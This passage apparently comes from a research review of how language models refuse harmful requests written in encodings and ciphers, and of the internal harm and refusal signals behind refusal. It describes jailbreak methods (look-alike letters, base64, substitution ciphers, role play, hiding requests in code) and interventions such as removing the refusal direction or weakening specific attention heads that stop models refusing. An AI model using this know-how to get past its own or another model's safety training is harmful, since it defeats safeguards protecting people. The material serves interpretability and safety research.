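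Llama could restate most of the harmless requests it refused, so an inability to decode them does not explain its zero gap. However, it may not have decoded them before refusing.

The same tests included two encodings that none of the models could read, and the models refused nearly everything in both sets when it was encoded that way. Base64 was also unreadable for all four models, including Llama-3.1-8B. This makes it more likely that the many safe responses Maddula recorded from that model on base64 prompts were refusals of the format.

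Only one other encoding was readable and gave reliable refusal counts on more than one model. It uses the bold letters that Unicode provides for mathematical formulas. Llama, Qwen and Tülu restated these requests perfectly, while Mistral could not read them at all.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Gap in bold letters (points) | Gap with look-alikes, same run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
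| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 41% | 18 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 9% | 77 | 59 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 44% | 6% | 38 | 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | Not defined | 25 |

Llama's total loss of the harm gap is therefore specific to that model and encoding, and doesn't show that encodings in general remove the gap. Tülu's results show that refusal rates for harmful requests can be misleading on their own. When the encoding changed from look-alikes to bold letters, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 93% to 44%, which could be mistaken for a collapse in safety. Its refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 51% to 6%, so the gap only narrowed from 42 to 38 percentage points.

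The bold letters also caused the models to miss refusals, while the look-alikes mostly did not. Tülu refused 95% of the harmful requests in plain text and 44% in bold, and Llama refused 92% and 59%. Both models could restate the bold requests when asked, so a simple inability to read them can't explain the drop.

### The template and the characters

A request in look-alike letters differs from its plain version in two ways. The characters have changed, and the template now tells the model that the text is encoded. Zhang and colleagues separated the two by putting ordinary, unencoded text inside the template. The gap lost then splits into two parts:

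gap lost = (plain gap − template-only gap) + (template-only gap − encoded gap)

They reran all three conditions for this test, so some figures differ slightly from those above. All values in the table are percentage points.

| Model | Plain gap | Template-only gap | Encoded gap | Lost to template | Lost to characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83 | 16 | −1 | 67 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82 | 80 | 55 | 2 | 25 |
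| Tülu-3-8B | 80 | 52 | 43 | 28 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 48 | 27 | −12 | 21 |

The template caused most of Llama's loss. Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%, although every word was still in plain English. The same template had almost no effect on Qwen, whose refusals of harmless requests went from 11% to 12%. Qwen lost its 25 points only when the characters changed. Tülu's loss came mainly from the template, and the nine points it lost from the change of characters could be chance. The template slightly widened the gap for Mistral, though that could be chance too.

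The split probably understates how much the look-alike letters affect Llama's refusals. Once the template had raised refusals of harmless requests to 83%, the letters could add at most 17 points, and they added 16. The experiment did not test look-alike letters without the template, so it can't show how Llama would react to them alone. The template-only prompts also describe readable text as encoded, and a model might refuse partly because of that mismatch.

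Earlier results from Wei and colleagues hint that the surrounding words matter. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand base64. It refused none of 32 harmful requests sent as bare base64 strings, and its responses were all confused or off topic. It refused 53% when a short instruction accompanied the strings, but only 6% when the prompt also asked for the answer in base64, so the effect depends heavily on the exact wording.

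Research on plain text suggests how a phrase could come to cause refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that safety training teaches models to associate refusal with harmless parts of harmful training requests, such as the way a person asks for help. Models refused harmless prompts containing these parts, but did so less often as the researchers reworded the prompts to resemble the training examples less. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found a similar effect of vocabulary in 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyber-defence competition. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words like "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. If Llama's safety training included encoded attacks with a typical introduction, that introduction could have come to cause refusals in the same way. Nobody has tested this for Zhang and colleagues' template.

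### When a judge counts an echo as a refusal

Models sometimes respond to an encoded prompt by only repeating the encoded text. Zhang and colleagues instructed their judge to count these echoes and irrelevant answers as refusals. To measure the effect, they gave the judge encoded text alone in place of a response 1,500 times, and it labeled every one a refusal. Adding encoded text to a real response changed the refusal rate by at most nine points, so the judge errs mainly when a response contains only encoded text.

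This error makes models look safer than they are. It also shrinks the harm gap if a model echoes harmful and harmless requests equally often. Zhang and colleagues recalculated each gap without the echoes and rejected the result if the gap moved by more than its margin of error. Look-alike letters passed this check on all four models. For Llama, 89 responses remained in one set and 74 in the other, and the gap moved by only 0.2 points. Extra-wide letters and invisible characters between letters each failed on three models. The check rejected encodings with large gaps somewhat more often, and this bias could make encodings look more damaging than they are.

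The refusal counts still include irrelevant answers. Two models from other families reviewed a sample of the judge's verdicts and labelled 63% and 49% of its "refusals" as echoes or irrelevant answers. The rates for encoded text are therefore better understood as how often a model did not engage with the request, and some of those responses would be comprehension failures in Maddula's classification. That share is probably small for Llama with look-alikes, because Maddula recorded comprehension failures on only 1% of that model's look-alike prompts, although those prompts had different wording.

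Zhang and colleagues do not report how often models gave harmful answers. The judge they used to detect such answers wrongly flagged between 61% and 70% of responses to harmless requests in plain text.

### Whether further training closes the distance

Llama-3.1-8B's chat version and Tülu 3 start from the same base model, but on requests written with look-alike letters, one has a harm gap of zero and the other has one of 45 points. The difference must come from the training each developer added.

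Tülu's developers have released a version of the model from after each of three training stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, direct preference optimization then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and the last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The training data include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to reduce needless refusals. Zhang and colleagues ran the 200 requests on all three versions.

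| | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: harmful refused | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Plain: harmless refused | 45% | 17% | 16% |
| Plain gap (points) | 55 | 79 | 80 |
| Look-alikes: harmful refused | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Look-alikes: harmless refused | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Look-alike gap (points) | 20 | 29 | 46 |
| Gap lost (points) | 35 | 50 | 34 |

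From the first version to the last, the look-alike gap grew by 26 points (interval 14 to 38). A benchmark with only harmful requests would not have shown this growth. It would have shown only a five-point fall in refusals of harmful look-alike requests, which could be chance and, if real, would look like a slight loss of safety. The plain gap grew by 25 points over the same stages, so the look-alike gap was 35 points smaller than the plain gap at the start and 34 points smaller at the end.

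Zhang and colleagues say that training lifts both conditions in parallel, which is true of the endpoints but not of the steps between them. Preference training added 24 points to the plain gap and nine to the encoded gap, while reinforcement learning added one point to the plain gap and 17 to the encoded gap. With 100 requests in each set, differences below about 15 points are hard to distinguish from noise, so the stage-by-stage pattern is only suggestive. The pattern would be odd if it held up, since the last stage is not mainly about safety.

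Nearly all the improvement came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. These refusals fell by almost the same amount in plain text as in encoded text. Zhang and colleagues first interpreted the drop for encoded requests as a sign that later training had restored the model's response to harm under encoding, but they withdrew that interpretation after measuring the plain condition. The final model still refuses 94% of harmful look-alike requests, so it distinguishes them from harmless ones better than the first version did. But the training appears to have made the model less likely to refuse in general, with no special benefit for encoded text.

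### False alarms in larger models

Handa and colleagues tested more capable models with a less direct measure. They rewrote 50 harmful requests so that each kept its alarming words but asked for something safe, such as how to neutralise a poison. They then encoded the rewritten requests with five ciphers. GPT-4o mini labelled each response safe or unsafe, and any "unsafe" label counted as a false alarm.

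The highest rate was 40%, for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with a cipher that replaces letters with grid coordinates. This rate counts responses that a judge labelled unsafe, and the judge would normally label a plain refusal safe, so the 40% can't be subtracted from a refusal rate on harmful requests to give a harm gap. Handa and colleagues read the responses and found that gpt-oss-20b often mentioned that it should not give harmful instructions, which the judge mistook for unsafe content. Under the same cipher, the judge labelled 48% of the responses to the original harmful requests unsafe, only eight points more, so some of that attack's apparent success may also be judge error.

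GPT-5 gave the clearest results, producing no responses labelled unsafe when Handa and colleagues sent the harmful requests through the five ciphers and answering the rewritten safe requests correctly. A model that decodes a request and then judges its content would behave this way. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-5 refused either set, so its harm gap is unknown. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that much stronger models behave like Llama-3.1-8B.

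### From refusal rates to recognition

A large harm gap is good evidence that a model has read something relevant to harm. Qwen refused 91% of the harmful look-alike requests and 30% of their harmless partners, so it must have extracted some difference from the text. Length does not explain the gap, because matching the two sets for length moved it by at most 2.4 points on any model. But the gap doesn't show when Qwen extracted the difference. Responses could run to 512 tokens, which is enough to write out a request in plain English and then refuse it.

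A gap of zero is much weaker evidence that recognition has failed, because refusal rates can't go above 100%. Take the six prompts from the earlier example, with harm scores of 10, 12 and 5 for the harmful ones and 7, 2 and 3 for the harmless ones. A model that refuses prompts scoring above 9 refuses two of the three harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, a gap of 67 points. If a template adds 8 to every score, the model refuses all six and the gap is zero. The order of the scores is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.89 and a probe would separate harmful from harmless prompts as well as before. This could explain Llama's result with look-alikes. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the models truly lost the distinction or refusal rates hit a ceiling, since all four models refused at least 91% of the encoded harmful requests.

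Llama's results in bold letters are harder to explain by a ceiling. It refused 41% of the harmless requests, up from 10% in plain text, and 59% of the harmful ones, down from 92%. A uniform push towards or away from refusal would have moved both rates in the same direction. Llama's refusals must have depended less on what the requests said. These results cover one model and one encoding, with 100 requests in each set, but both changes are far larger than the few points by which the gap varied between repeated runs.

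Refusal counts don't show where the connection between harm and refusal fails. Llama could restate the bold requests, so it probably read them, but the counts would be the same whether the harm signal formed too late, formed weakly, or formed normally and had no effect on the answer. Zhang and colleagues tried to narrow down these possibilities with a probe but withdrew the result.

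## Harmfulness and refusal as separate internal signals

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it only if recognition and refusal are at least partly separate inside the model. Experiments with plain-text requests suggest that models have one signal for harmfulness and another for refusal, although the link between them differs from model to model. Researchers disagree more about which signal fails when a reworded prompt gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

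### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction by computing a difference in means at the final tokens of the prompt. Adding this direction to the activations on harmless requests made the models refuse them, and removing it from the activations on harmful requests largely stopped the refusals.

In the two-number example used earlier, the direction is (3, 1). Adding it to the average harmless activation, (1, 1), gives (4, 2), the average harmful activation. To remove a direction, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

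x′ = x − (x · r)r

Here r is the direction scaled to length 1, and x · r is the projection of x onto it. The activation of harmful prompt B changes from (4, 0) to (0.4, −1.2), whose projection onto r is zero.

Removing refusal in this way does not always damage a model's ability to tell right from wrong. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3-7B. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgements fell only from 75% to 73%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same operation cut accuracy from 75% to 60%, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect.

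The refusal direction also does not depend on particular words. Wang et al. (2025) report in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that a direction computed in one language works in others, provided that safety training covered the first language. Translation, like encoding, replaces nearly every token, but models have usually seen far more text in other human languages than in ciphers.

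The direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal, because the models refused most of the harmful requests used to compute it and answered most of the harmless ones. Many researchers nevertheless used the projection onto the direction as a measure of harmfulness.

### Two token positions

Researchers can't separate harmfulness from refusal if a model refuses every harmful request and accepts every harmless one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* therefore uses harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. All were plain instructions with no attempt to bypass the model's training. The experiments covered Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models.

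Zhao and colleagues found the centres of two reference clusters, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which centre the exceptional requests were closer to. They did this at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing markers.

| Request | Model's response | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
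|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Accepts | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless | Refuses | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the last instruction token group by whether the request is harmful, while activations a few tokens later group by whether the model is about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues also looked at all the other closing tokens and at three tokens before them. The last instruction token was the only position where both the harmful requests that the model accepted and the harmless requests that it refused grouped by harmfulness in every model.

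They raise an objection to their own reading. The model might accept a harmful request because it has mistaken it for a harmless one. The activation at the last prompt token would then sit in the harmless cluster even if that position represented harmfulness rather than refusal, so the clusters alone can't show which of the two it represents.

Researchers can compute a harm direction at the last instruction token in the same way as the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two is only about 0.1, which means they are about 84 degrees apart, close to a right angle. They still overlap more than two random directions in a space of this size, which typically have a cosine of about 0.01. The harm direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did, so a single averaged harm direction may work better for some kinds of harm than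 for others.

A harm score read at the last instruction token can depend on which token that is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed harm directions in models from 75 pretraining runs and measured how much of the variation in their scores came from the final token. In 71 of the runs, the final token explained the scores. After a correction for the final token, models trained on the same data still had related scores, with a mean corrected correlation of 0.74 across most of the data mixtures, so the direction also captured something besides endings. But if harmful and harmless requests tend to end differently, for example in their punctuation, part of the apparent harm signal will come from that difference. Encoding a request makes this worse because it can change the final token. "Bake a cake" ends in a word, while its base64 version ends in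 an equals sign, so the harm score at that token can change even if the model's understanding does not.

### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues next added each direction to the activations on harmless requests. Both directions made the models refuse, so this intervention couldn't distinguish between them. The researchers needed a task in which recognising harm and producing words of refusal would lead to different answers.

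The researchers kept the request but added a question after it asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. It should therefore sound agreeable when it recognises harm and sound as if it is refusing when it does not. The researchers then changed the activations along each direction and recorded the answer.

| Request | No intervention | Harm direction | Refusal direction added |
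|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harm direction reversed the answer in both rows. Adding it produces a refusal in the ordinary task but "Certainly" in this one, so it can't simply push the model towards negative words. One would expect these results if the direction affected the model's assessment of the request.

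The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker than it looks. The model already answered "No" on harmless requests, so the unchanged answer could mean either that its judgement stayed the same or that the direction pushed it towards "No". The results on harmful requests are more informative. There, adding the refusal direction produced "No", which taken literally means that the request is harmless. A push towards refusal is unlikely to make a model judge a request less harmful, so the direction probably favoured the word "No" regardless of the question.

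A reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" isn't a refusal, because refusing means declining to answer, and that the result might even count against the claim that the refusal direction controls refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the name describes what the direction usually does, and that it may work in a shallow way, by making the model produce words it has learned to use when refusing. Without the forced choice, they expected the model to sometimes decline to answer and sometimes say something like "No". They accepted most of the objection, but the result for the harm direction doesn't depend on whether "No" counts as a refusal.

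Replication is a more serious concern. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test by adding a harm direction, which flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter test on Llama, which gave all the added vectors the same length and included random directions for comparison, the harm direction flipped no answers and moved replies slightly towards "safe". An earlier attempt with the plain difference between averages had also found no effect, apparently because the vector was too short. The causal evidence is therefore reasonably good for some models but poor for Llama-3.1-8B, which appears in many studies of encoded requests. Because these experiments push activations by chosen, sometimes large, amounts, they also don't show how much the harm direction contributes to refusal in an ordinary run.

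### Do jailbreaks weaken the harm signal?

A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Encoding the request is one kind, but most research on activations concerns others, such as role play, persuasion or strings of apparently meaningless characters.

Zhao and colleagues tested jailbreaks based on added character strings, persuasion and prompt templates, but not base64 or ciphers. The refusal signal fell overall, while the harm signal stayed high for some of the prompts, as the "unused" explanation requires. They used the harm signal to build a detector that classifies a request by its nearest harm cluster. It correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had worked against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The detector missed the other quarter, so the harm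 signal did not stay high every time.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests across seven chat models. They took most of the jailbreaks from Wei and colleagues but left out those that used base64 or ROT13. To find a harm direction, they compared each harmful request with a harmless rewrite that kept most of the wording. In most models, successful jailbreaks made the activations at the end of the instruction less similar to that direction. The drop in similarity was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

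But the size of the drop did not predict how often a method worked. Asking for the answer as a poem reduced the harm signal more than most other methods did, but it worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. One role-play method reduced the signal much less and worked on 96% of requests to Qwen1.5 14B.

Ball and colleagues then tested how much the harm signal affected jailbreak success. They averaged the change each jailbreak made to the model's activations, then subtracted the resulting vector while the model processed prompts that used other jailbreaks. In Vicuna 13B, this cut the success rate of previously successful prompts from 100% to about 2%. When they first removed the harm direction from the vectors, the success rate fell only to 48%, compared with 66% for a random vector, which suggests that most of the protective effect came from the harm component. In MPT 7B, removing that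 component made little difference, with success rates of 5% and 7%.

These results don't show that the lost component was harm rather than refusal. Ball and colleagues validated their harm direction by showing that it made models refuse harmless questions, but both Zhao and colleagues' harm direction and their refusal direction do that, so this test can't distinguish the two. Because activations at the end of an instruction may already encode refusal, Ball and colleagues repeated the measurement with a direction averaged over the whole instruction. The harm signal fell again, though by less in every model except MPT 7B.

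The two studies also define suppression differently. Zhao and colleagues check whether an activation is still closer to the harmful cluster, while Ball and colleagues check whether it is less similar to the harm direction than it would be without the jailbreak. If a jailbreak lowered a prompt's score from 12 to 10 in the two-number example, Ball and colleagues would count this as suppression, but Zhao and colleagues would count the harm signal as present because 10 is still above the midpoint of 9.

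Different jailbreaks may also affect different signals. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm and refusal signals separately for three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in *HARC*. Role play left the harm signal intact and reduced the refusal signal. Rewording the request lowered the harm signal and raised the refusal signal. Hiding the request inside computer code reduced both signals to about the level of harmless prompts. This last attack is the closest of the three to an encoding, although it doesn't transform the letters by a fixed rule.

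The rewording result is puzzling because the models answered those prompts despite a raised refusal signal. Either the signal was too weak, or the projection at that layer doesn't predict refusal well. Chua and colleagues highlight layer 27 of Llama's 32, where the harm and refusal directions are most distinct, but the directions nearly coincide at layer 12. Their harmful and harmless prompts also come from two different collections, so the harm direction could reflect differences in style or in how the prompts end.

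The harm signal returned once the models began to answer. Over the first 32 tokens of the reply, it was strong for role play and rewording and moderate for the code attack. By then the models were writing harmful text, so the signal may reflect that text rather than an understanding of the prompt.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, scored individual attention heads by how much each added to the refusal direction. From about 10,000 attack prompts, they kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbroken one, leaving 176 pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B. The attacks they name use optimised text, rewording or long series of examples, and none uses base64 or a cipher.

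In Llama-3-8B, 80 heads that distinguished harmful from harmless requests kept roughly the same scores under attack. Another 21 weakened, mostly in the first four layers, and 17 strengthened, mainly in the middle layers. Llama-2-7B had a similar division. Reducing the contribution of eight of the heads that weakened made Llama-3-8B answer plain harmful requests 95% of the time and Llama-2-7B 82% of the time. Doing the same to about 20 random heads reduced those rates to 4% and 10%. Weakening a small group of heads can therefore disable refusal while many others keep responding to harmfulness, but real jailbreaks may work in additional ways.

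Two of their results weaken the case that the surviving signal is intact recognition of harm. Average activation in the middle layers under attack was 56% of its level on plain harmful requests in Llama-2-7B and 72% in Llama-3-8B, so the overall signal had weakened. Yin and colleagues also traced each head's score back to individual words. The harmful request itself affected the vulnerable and strengthened heads about equally, but the attack's wording lowered the vulnerable heads' scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the strengthened heads' scores by the same amount. The strengthened heads might therefore detect attack-like wording rather than harm. Testing this would require putting harmless requests into the same wording, which the head analysis did not do. Evaluations of encoded requests have the same gap when they include only harmful ones.

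Successful jailbreaks may not share a single internal signature. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict from the last token of the prompt whether each attempt would succeed. When the training data covered every method, accuracy exceeded 80% for three of the five models and was at least 70% for the other two. On a method left out of training, average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing, except in Ministral 8B. When Kirch and colleagues used the probes to change the models' behaviour, probes with a small hidden layer, which can capture patterns that no single direction can, had larger and more reliable effects than linear probes.

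All the requests in that experiment were harmful, so the probes learned to distinguish effective attacks from ineffective ones. A probe's failure on a new attack therefore doesn't show that the harm signal has changed. The attack methods include leetspeak, and some come from the collection by Wei and colleagues, which contains base64. But the main accuracy figures pool all the methods, so they don't show how the models represented encoded requests.

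| Study | What it measured | Effect of successful jailbreaks | Base64 or ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* | Nearness to harmful and harmless clusters | Refusal fell; harm stayed high for some | None in the categories tested |
| Ball and colleagues | Similarity to a harm direction | Fell in most models | Left out deliberately |
| Chua and colleagues | Harm and refusal directions | Depended on the attack; hiding requests in code lowered both | None among the three attacks |
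| Yin and colleagues | Each head's contribution to refusal | Some heads fell, others held or rose | None among the attacks named |
| Kirch and colleagues | Whether an attack would succeed | Predictors differed between attacks | Leetspeak included; main figures pooled |

The studies show that many jailbreaks weaken the harm signal without erasing it, while some mainly affect refusal. Which effect is larger depends on both the attack and the model, so the results don't support a general claim that jailbroken models still register harm or that they fail to.

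### What refusal depends on

A harm signal that survives a jailbreak matters only if refusal normally depends on it. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) tested whether it does by pushing activations along a direction for recognising harm. In Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the push changed how the model interpreted the input in more than 74% of cases, and over 93% of those changes led to refusal. In Llama 3.1, it did so in 42% of cases, but the model rarely refused and instead produced negative text with warnings about nine times out of ten. So a harm signal that doesn't lead to refusal is easier to imagine in Llama 3.1 than in the other two.

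Harm recognition and refusal can be loosely connected partly because they develop at different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson followed OLMo-3-7B from early training to the finished chat model. The directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text had almost reached their final form by the end of pretraining, before any safety training, and later training only rotated them once. The refusal direction had little precursor before chat training, and its cosine with the closest equivalent in the earlier model was 0.155. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harm signal.

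Reblitz-Richardson then tested how much of this moral content affects refusal, using 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as embezzling an employer's money and keeping honest accounts. The experiment swapped activations between the two requests in each pair, first in full and then only along a limited number of moral directions. The table gives the share of the full swap's effect that each limited swap reproduced.

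| Moral directions swapped | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Adding more of the 16 moral directions continued to affect the model's judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. Swapping a single harm direction, which lies partly outside those 16, reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. About three quarters of what drives refusal lay outside the 16 moral directions. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to depend on a fairly narrow harm signal, not on everything the model represents about right and wrong.

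The result is tentative even for OLMo. The confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero, and the effects are changes in internal signals, not in how often the model refused. OLMo refuses only about 17% of the most clearly harmful requests in a graded set, so there is little refusal behaviour to explain. Llama-3.1-8B showed a different pattern: the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs for a firm conclusion.

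If refusal in some models depends on a narrow signal, a harm probe could succeed on encoded requests by detecting moral content that doesn't affect refusal. For instance, the model might register that a request involves dishonesty without forming the signal that normally leads it to refuse. A high probe score would then correctly reflect what the model represents but would be misleading as an explanation of why it answered.

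The same experiments suggest that models differ in how early they must detect harm for it to affect refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing harmful content from the activations consistently lowered the refusal signal in layers below 15 but no longer did so at layer 16, apparently because refusal was already determined by then. In OLMo, the removal still lowered the signal at layer 16. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20b could switch to refusing even later. It refused all seven harmless requests tested when Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that argued they were harmful. Decoding a request halfway through the layers might therefore be too late to affect refusal in Llama but early enough in OLMo.

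### Why the results may not carry over to encodings

Most of the jailbreaks in these studies leave the request, or a paraphrase of it, in readable words, so a harm signal can form even if the surrounding text prevents a refusal. With an encoded request, the model has to recover the words first. A harm signal that survives role play is therefore weak evidence about whether one forms from base64. The attack that hid requests in code is a closer comparison, and under that attack the harm signal before the answer was about as low as for harmless prompts.

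The plain-text experiments show that a model can represent harm without refusing, so the "unused" explanation is possible for an encoded request. Testing whether it is correct in a particular case requires experiments on encoded text. Frank ran one with a substitution cipher and measured how the cipher affected the gate heads, the middle-layer attention heads whose output helps start a refusal.

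## Where the signal for refusal is lost under a substitution cipher

Frank's study is the most direct causal test so far of how encoding a prompt affects refusal. It tests Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Gemma-2-2B, all small chat models. Frank first traced how a plain-text prompt leads to refusal in each model, then encoded the prompts with a substitution cipher and looked for the step that failed.

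Phi and Gemma received 120 harmful requests, most of them from the public collection HarmBench, each paired with a harmless request of similar structure. Qwen instead received 120 questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China. For example, a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 was paired with the same question about the Berlin Wall. The Qwen results therefore concern political censorship, not harm. By an automated count, Qwen refused only nine of the 120 sensitive questions, including all eight about Tiananmen Square, and gave factual, slanted or evasive answers to nearly all the rest.

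### From detection to refusal in plain text

Frank proposes that refusal happens in three steps. By the middle layers, activations on sensitive prompts differ from those on harmless ones along a single direction, the detection direction. A gate head in a middle layer responds to that difference with a small output at the last token of the prompt. Later heads, called amplifiers, strengthen the signal for refusal. In Qwen, the gate is in layer 17 and the main amplifiers are in layers 22 and 23. In Phi, the gate is in layer 13 and the strongest amplifier is in layer 16. Gemma's gate is also in layer 13.

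The evidence for the first step comes from changing the detection signal for plain-text prompts. When Frank subtracted enough of the detection direction from Qwen's activations, the model stopped refusing the Tiananmen questions and answered them factually. In Phi, the same operation turned refusals of harmful requests into other responses. A companion study, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), argues that most evaluations miss the link between detecting a topic and acting on it because they check only whether a model encodes a dangerous concept and whether it refuses.

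The gate is hard to find with the usual method, direct logit attribution, which measures how much a head's output directly favours refusal words over answer words. It does this by comparing the output with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. A head that works mainly by influencing other heads will score low on this measure, even if it is important. Qwen's gate contributes less than 1% of the total and ranked between 177th and 294th out of 1,152 heads, depending on which words Frank compared.

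Activation swaps can find such a head because they include its effects on later layers. Frank classes a head as a gate if it passes both the necessity and the sufficiency test, and as an amplifier if it passes only the necessity test. In the necessity test, the gates account for only 1.1% of the gap between sensitive and harmless prompts in Qwen, 3.4% in Phi (as noted above), and 8.4% in Gemma. Chance is unlikely to explain the gate's score, at least in Qwen. Frank randomly reversed the signs of the paired results 10,000 times, and the highest score among the ten tested heads never reached the gate's actual score, which was 41 times the average of those highest scores.

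To test whether the gate influences the later heads, Frank used a *knockout*, which sets one head's output to zero and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The table shows how the knockout affected the later heads' direct push towards refusal.

| Model | Later heads tested | Push fell | Push rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 2 | 1 |

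Most of the later heads therefore depend partly on the gate. In Phi, however, the strongest amplifier's push rose, contrary to the simple picture of a gate feeding an amplifier, and one of the four falls could be chance. Two heads before the gate in Gemma provide a check on the method, because the gate cannot affect them. Their contributions still changed by about 0.001 or less, compared with falls of 0.005 and 0.010 in the two later heads. The changes in the earlier heads are probably artefacts, because the measure scales every head's contribution by the overall size of the final activation, which the knockout alters.

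The evidence that these heads control actual refusals is weaker. Phi keeps refusing when its gate is disabled, and human raters found much the same in a sample of its plain-text responses. It refused all 33 harmful requests without an intervention, 32 with an intervention on the gate alone, and 14 with one on 26 heads. In Gemma, an intervention on all the identified groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29. The gate helps to start a refusal, but these models can also refuse without it, so a cipher that disabled only the gate would probably not stop Phi refusing.

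### What the cipher changes

The cipher replaces each letter with another according to a random one-to-one mapping. The encoded prompts came in a template. The models mostly treated the input as a puzzle and began to decode it. According to automated labels, Phi refused 99% of the harmful requests in plain text and none in cipher.

Frank measured the projection of the activations onto the detection direction, then repeated the swap tests on the gate.

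| Model | Gate layer | Layer where score was taken | Score, plain | Score, encoded | Fall in score | Fall in gate's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 16 | 37.1 | 4.3 | 88% | About 99% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 14 | 97.6 | 28.9 | 70% | About 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 35 | 142.3 | 48.5 | 66% | 70% |

All the scores in the table come from layers after the gate. Qwen's score comes from the last layer, 18 layers after the gate, so it can't show what information reached the gate. At the gate layer itself, the encoded prompts look like harmless ones. In a pilot with eight prompts on Qwen, encoded sensitive prompts averaged 5.1 at layer 17 and harmless plain prompts averaged 7.3.

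The percentage drops are also hard to interpret because harmless prompts don't score zero. In Qwen, harmless prompts average 110.5 at the last layer. Plain sensitive prompts score only about 32 points higher, and encoded sensitive prompts score 62 points lower. The cipher probably moves activations along this direction for reasons unrelated to politics. Otherwise, the scores would mean that an encoded question about Tiananmen Square is far less sensitive than a plain question about the Berlin Wall.

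If so, the cipher could lower every score and leave the prompts in the same order, like the hypothetical encoding in the two-number example, so a low score doesn't show that the model has lost the distinction between sensitive and harmless prompts. To rule this out, researchers would need to encode the harmless prompts too. Frank's layer-by-layer comparison includes only plain sensitive prompts, plain harmless prompts and encoded sensitive prompts. It shows that encoded sensitive prompts score lower than plain ones at the gate layer, but not whether a harm signal separates encoded harmful requests from encoded harmless ones. The comparison also doesn't test plain text inside the template. Zhang and colleagues found that a template alone could greatly change how often Llama-3.1-8B refused, so some of the shift here may come from the template rather than the cipher.

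The gate's own behaviour is better evidence. Under the cipher, swapping the gate's output made almost no difference in Phi or Gemma. The gate kept more of its influence in Qwen, where the effect fell by 70% in the necessity test and 35% in the sufficiency test. These figures average the absolute size of the effect over prompts and measure movement along the detection direction, so a 99% fall does not mean that 99% of the cause of refusal has gone.

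Other heads in Phi lost much less than the gate. The gate's direct push towards refusal fell 78%, from 0.74 to 0.16, while the strongest amplifier's push fell from 1.45 to 1.08, and one head in layer 29 kept its full contribution. Some of what remains may be unrelated to the request. Frank compared every head's contribution to the detection direction with and without the cipher, and heads that depended on the readable text supplied about 77% of the positive contributions in each model. The other 23% came from heads whose contributions changed too little to meet the study's threshold.

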